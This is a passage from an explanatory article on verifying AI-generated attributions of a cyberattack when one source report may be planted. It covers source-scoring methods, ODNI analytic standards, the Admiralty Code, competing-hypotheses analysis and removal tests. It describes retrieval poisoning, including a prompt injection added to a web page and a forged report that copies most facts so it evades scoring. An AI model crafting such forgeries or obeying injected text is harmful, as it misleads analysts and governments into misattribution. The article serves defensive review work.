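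A single planter can more easily tell the truth about everything except the culprit. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a source that reverses a share φ of its positions keeps a fraction 1 − 2φ of its score. If an honest report scores 0.107, as in the Natural Questions test, a planted one stays above the threshold of 0.06 until φ reaches about 22%. A planted report that copied 19 facts from the other nine reports and changed only the state responsible would have a φ of 5% and would pass easily. The strongest guarantee does not cover such small deviations, which the researchers did not consider a primary concern, although changing one claim can be enough to cause a misattribution.

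Copying is a problem here too. Jiang and colleagues recommend deleting near-duplicates before scoring, because their proofs assume that sources don't repeat one another's errors. Yet the four detailed correct sources in the main test were paraphrases of one reference passage. TTS scored them higher because they agreed, and would have done the same if that passage had been wrong.

The researchers also tried 43 questions with real web pages, adding a prompt injection to one of the pages. TTS raised the share of correct answers from 46.3% to 65.9%. The injected page scored 0.02, well below the truthful pages at 0.05 to 0.06, but the deceptive source scored 0.047, almost as high as the lowest-scoring truthful page.

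TTS treats a lone report better than a vote does if the report adds a claim without contradicting the others. A claim that no other source mentions doesn't count against its source, and it can appear in the final summary if the source is judged reliable on its other claims. The same rule would protect an invented server in the planted grid report. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method provides no basis for preferring a lone report that contradicts the others. They suggest giving reputable sources more weight, so that one can outweigh many weak ones. The reputations would have to come from outside the retrieved documents, and a convincing forgery of a reputable source would get the same extra weight as a genuine report.

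## How analysts can check an attribution a model has written

Automatic voting and source scoring use only the documents in the collection, so they can't establish who really wrote a report or where its author got the facts. A human reviewer can check outside the collection, for example by asking the grid operator about a server address or asking a newspaper where its story came from. Intelligence agencies have rules for this kind of checking, though they wrote most of them for analysts who read the reports themselves.

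### What the US standards require

Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, provide much of what a reviewer needs. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers the reasoning in a report. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, including each source's access, motives and possible deception. They must also separate information from their own assumptions and judgements, assess plausible alternatives, and acknowledge significant contrary information. A summary that states only that State A carried out the intrusion would break the rule on contrary information, even if State A is guilty.

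The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability that something happened, and analysts express it in fixed terms: "likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. Confidence is how well the evidence supports that estimate, which can depend on the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts are not allowed to put the two in the same sentence. According to a paper from National Intelligence University, senior readers' questions showed that such sentences confused them.

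Under ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. They would normally cite a government statement once, for example, rather than cite four newspaper articles that rewrote it. ODNI also strongly encourages a short overview of the sources, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the main judgements, and which ones corroborate or conflict with one another. If a source can change, as a web page can, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. That record would help if a planter edited or deleted the tenth report after the model had summarised it.

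Two provisions make tracing harder. Agencies remove the sourcing from reports they release to the public, so an outsider can't trace a government statement about the grid back to an intercept. In a crisis, an agency may also send out a report without full sourcing and take up to 30 days to supply it, by which time a government may have acted on the attribution.

ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), extended these duties to AI. Staff remain accountable for any analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable. They must also normally tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the material. Such a notice might have led officials to question the report on the Chinese ship sooner. However, most of the directive doesn't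 apply to free public chatbots that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who pastes ten reports into one of these chatbots must still meet the analytic standards, but has no guarantee that it will show which report each claim came from.

A separate citation standard from December 2024 covers AI-generated reporting, according to Federal News Network. Citing the model doesn't replace citing the reports, because Directive 206 still calls for the most original source.

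It is less clear whether a model can meet the standards by itself. McMahon (2024) suggested that it may be time to re-examine Directive 203 now that analysts have AI tools. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* is a short research proposal on how to verify a model's compliance, with no method or results. Models can give different answers to identical inputs and can invent sources, which the proposal identifies as obstacles. A reviewer should therefore open every report the summary cites and run the question more than once.

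### Grading the source and the information separately

NATO and several intelligence services use the Admiralty Code to grade each piece of information twice. They grade the source's record from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if they cannot judge it. They grade the information itself from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if they cannot judge its truth.

The unknown research company behind the tenth report would get an F. Its claim might get a 5 because it contradicts nine others. The claim in the four newspaper articles could get a 1 if the journalists found their own informants, but not if they rewrote the government statement, because confirmation has to come from a different source.

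Grading the source and its information separately also helps analysts avoid dismissing a reliable source that disagrees with others. CERT Polska contradicted an earlier attribution of the Polish energy attack, so a strict grader might have marked its finding A5 or B5. That combination gives an analyst a reason to investigate, whereas a single averaged score would make the report look mediocre and easy to ignore. In practice, evaluators mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, so they may mark down a good source because its information is surprising, or accept a doubtful claim because they trust the source.

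A model could suggest the number, since it can compare the reports' claims. It has much less evidence for the letter, because whoever planted the tenth report controls everything in it, including the company's description of itself.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a method for avoiding confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether each piece is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well is disregarded because, like a report with a likelihood ratio of 1, it doesn't help the analyst choose between them.

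For the grid intrusion, the columns should not be limited to "State A" and "State B". A column for "State B, leaving traces that point to State A" would show that the malware analyses fit a false flag as well as they fit State A's guilt. Another column, for "State A, with a false report planted to blame State B", would show that the tenth report is also consistent with State A's guilt. A model asked only to choose between the two states would probably not raise either possibility.

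But an analyst who only counts the marks in the table is taking a majority vote. Nine reports count against State B and one against State A, even if all nine repeat the same mistaken statement. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, arguing that assessing evidence item by item discourages analysts from considering how the items depend on one another. The analyst needs to trace the reports to their origins before filling in the table, and then give each origin one row.

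The experimental evidence for ACH is mixed. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, participants gave more weight to new evidence that supported their current belief, although the belief didn't affect whether they saw the evidence as supporting or contradicting it. An analyst who already suspected State B might likewise describe the tenth report correctly and still give it too much weight. ACH reduced this bias in the experiment.

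A later test with working analysts was less encouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had recently trained in ACH with others from the same cohort who had not. The ACH group's probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent with the rules of probability. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, found that among the 50 analysts in the experiment, those using ACH were less likely to use relevant base rates, the figures for how common each explanation was before any new evidence.

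This experiment was a hard test for ACH because the method departs from Bayes' rule when the explanations start out far from equally likely, as they did here. The evidence was also cleaner than an analyst's usual material. Karvetski and Mandel (2023) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that earlier evaluations of ACH used numerical evidence that everyone assumed to be accurate, whereas in the grid case the accuracy of the evidence is the main thing in doubt. The results give little reason to expect ACH to produce better probabilities, though it may still be useful for listing explanations that a model left out.

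### Reviewing the ten reports

The analyst reads the reports before the model's summary, because a fluent summary could influence what they look for. For each report, the analyst asks how its author learned who was responsible. In this invented example, the nine reports that name State A trace back to four original sources.

| Origin | Reports that depend on it | Main evidence | State named |
|---|---|---|---|
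| Grid operator | Its forensic report | Logs from the control network | A |
| First security company | Its analysis | Similarity to State A's malware | A |
| Second security company | Its analysis | Servers that State A has used before | A |
| Intercept | Agency extract, government statement, four newspaper articles | A conversation between officers | A |
| Unknown research company | The tenth report | Server addresses and a malware description | B |

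The reviewer should also ask where the evidence came from. If both security companies studied files that the grid operator gave them, one false flag could have misled the operator and both companies, even though the companies did their analyses separately. The intercept would then be the only evidence from outside the damaged network.

The reviewer next lists the claims and notes which reports contain each one. Several reports may describe the same malware, while only the tenth claims that State B controlled a certain server. The attribution to State B depends on that claim, so the reviewer can ask the operator to search its logs for the server's address. If the logs are complete and the address isn't there, the intruders did not use that server to reach the network. If the address is there, the report's author knew something about the intrusion, but that doesn't prove that State B controlled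 the server, because the real attackers could have supplied a genuine address to make a false report convincing.

Software can help build such a list. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) gave models three training exercises for intelligence analysts, each with 41 to 111 reports, some of them irrelevant. Without help, the models mostly produced superficial summaries. The researchers then had a model build "evidence trees", which link each piece of evidence to its report and each hypothesis to the evidence below it. A reviewer can trace a conclusion to the reports it came from and distinguish information from inference, a distinction Directive 203 requires.

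The trees made the records easier to follow, but the reasoning remained superficial. In the exercise with 41 reports, the full system had an F1 score of 0.81 for separating relevant from irrelevant reports, while ordinary clustering scored 0.65. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The irrelevant reports were distractions rather than forgeries, and a planted report about the right intrusion would count as relevant and go into the tree with the rest.

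The analyst then checks the summary against the list, or has the model rewrite it. An acceptable version might read:

"State A very likely carried out the intrusion. Nine reports name State A, but they trace back to four original sources. One report, by a research company with no known record, names State B based on a server that no other source mentions. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because three of the four original sources examined the same files."

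The first sentence gives the likelihood and the last gives the confidence. "Very likely" also fits the earlier odds calculation, in which four origins set against a report with a 20% chance of being planted favour State A by about 6 to 1, or 86%. The shared files might lower that figure, which is one reason to state the confidence separately. The analyst should set both the likelihood and the confidence from the table of origins, not from the model's stated confidence, which was a poor guide in Shah and Ozgur's experiment.

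### Removing one report at a time

A summary may cite the government statement even though the model's answer depended on the tenth report. An analyst can test that dependence directly with a removal test, which means asking the model the same question 20 times with all ten reports and then 20 times with each report left out. That makes 20 + 10 × 20 = 220 runs.

Each run should start a new conversation with the same model, question and settings. The order of the reports should change from run to run, because models can favour a particular position in the text. The analyst sorts the answers into those that name State A, those that name State B, and those that name both or neither. The influence of report i on the choice of State B is then

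influence of i = (share naming State B with all ten) − (share naming State B without i)

The table shows invented results for three models. Each figure is the number of runs, out of 20, that named State B.

| Reports in the context | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 17 | 1 | 16 |
| Without the tenth report | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Without the intercept extract | 18 | 12 | 17 |
| Without any one of the other eight | 15–19 | 0–3 | 14–18 |

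Model X names State B because of the tenth report, whose influence is 17/20 − 1/20 = 0.80. Removing any other report makes almost no difference. Before using the answer, the analyst needs to find out who wrote the tenth report and whether anyone can confirm its claims.

Model Y correctly names State A in the first row, but that answer depends on the intercept extract. Without the extract, the model names State B in 12 runs. The analyst should therefore check the extract as carefully as the tenth report.

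Model Z names State B even when no report in its context does. The tenth report can't be the cause, so the model may have learned in training to attribute such attacks to State B. Swapping the two states' names in all the reports would help confirm this.

A small difference between two sets of runs may be due to chance. If a model names each state about half the time, the difference between two sets of 20 runs has a standard deviation of √(2 × 20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2 runs, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 6. Because the analyst makes ten comparisons, a threshold of 9 is safer. Model X's gap of 16 and Model Y's gap of 11 both exceed it.

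The test can also help show whether the planted report displaced the others. If the model names State B when it relies on its own search results but State A when the analyst puts all ten reports in the context, the search probably caused the error.

### Where the removal test fails

The test measures how much an answer depends on a report, not whether the report is true. Model X depends on a false report in much the same way as Model Y depends on a genuine intercept. The pattern would also look the same if a model attributed the Polish attack to the FSB and changed its answer only when CERT Polska's report was missing.

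A change of answer also does not prove that the model reasoned badly. In the earlier odds calculation with five honest origins, one trusted dissenting report was enough to change a careful reader's answer too.

In the grid example, an analyst could have guessed Model X's result without the test because only one report names State B. The test is more useful when the influence is harder to see. In the WhisperGate trial, for instance, removing the added background reports one at a time might have shown whether a single report moved Ember Bear to the top of ChatGPT's list.

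Removing reports one at a time can fail to reveal the planted ones if there are two. Suppose the planter also wrote an eleventh report that names State B. Removing either the tenth or the eleventh leaves the other to mislead the model, so no single removal changes the answer. Testing every pair among the eleven reports would require 1,100 runs, with 20 runs for each of the 55 pairs.

Removing reports by origin takes fewer runs. The table of origins has five groups, so the analyst needs six sets of 20 runs, one with every report and five with one group left out, for a total of 120. If the eleventh report came from the same research company as the tenth, both would be removed together and the answer would change. Grouping also prevents a similar mistake with the honest reports. Removing one newspaper article has little effect if three others repeat it, so the analyst might wrongly conclude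 that the answer doesn't depend on the intercept.

The removal test works only if the reviewer recognises the common origin. A reviewer could have put the Iranian operation's invented journalists in separate groups, and the test would then have missed them.

### How well people review such reports

A review can be unreliable even when a person is in charge of it. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 people grade 64 reports using a scoring guide that ODNI had developed from Directive 203. The graders were humanities postgraduates who had experience marking essays, and they trained together for two hours. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1, and values below 0.40 counted as poor.

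| Number of graders | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

A single grader's score therefore predicted another's poorly. Averaging three graders' scores raised agreement to around the threshold for "good", and the researchers recommend using at least three. Leaving out the criterion on charts and other visual material raised agreement for three graders to 0.76, so part of the disagreement had little to do with reasoning.

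These results measure the graders' consistency, not their ability to catch errors. People wrote the reports, and the exercises contained all the information needed to solve them, so the graders never had to trace a source or expose a forgery. Marcoci and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether reports that meet the standards are more accurate. A model's summary could score well for clear argument and careful wording even if it named the wrong state, and three graders who saw only that summary might all approve it.

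Reviewers probably do better when they can search the whole collection of reports, not only read the evidence the model chose. In Shah and Ozgur's small comparison, people who could search the articles did well even though one was false, whereas the human experts in Wan and colleagues' study found most of the fabricated evidence credible. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that reviewers should have this access.

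Heavy use of AI may also make reviewers less careful. Nicholas Clark, a former special operations intelligence officer, argues in CTC Sentinel (2025) that overreliance on AI models could weaken analysts' skills. He cites an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than the other groups and increasingly copied and pasted. The experiment tested essay writing, so it gives reason for concern about reviewers but doesn't measure how many misattributions they miss.

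Marcoci and colleagues tested scoring against the standards, and the ACH experiments tested how people judge competing explanations. None of them measured whether tracing origins, listing claims by source, requiring the summary to name the dissenting report, or removing reports one at a time helps a reviewer catch a planted document. A useful trial would give reviewers model-written summaries with the underlying reports and ask only some reviewers to use these checks. The lone dissenting report would be false in some cases and true in others. The researchers could then count the false attributions reviewers caught and the accurate dissents they wrongly rejected.
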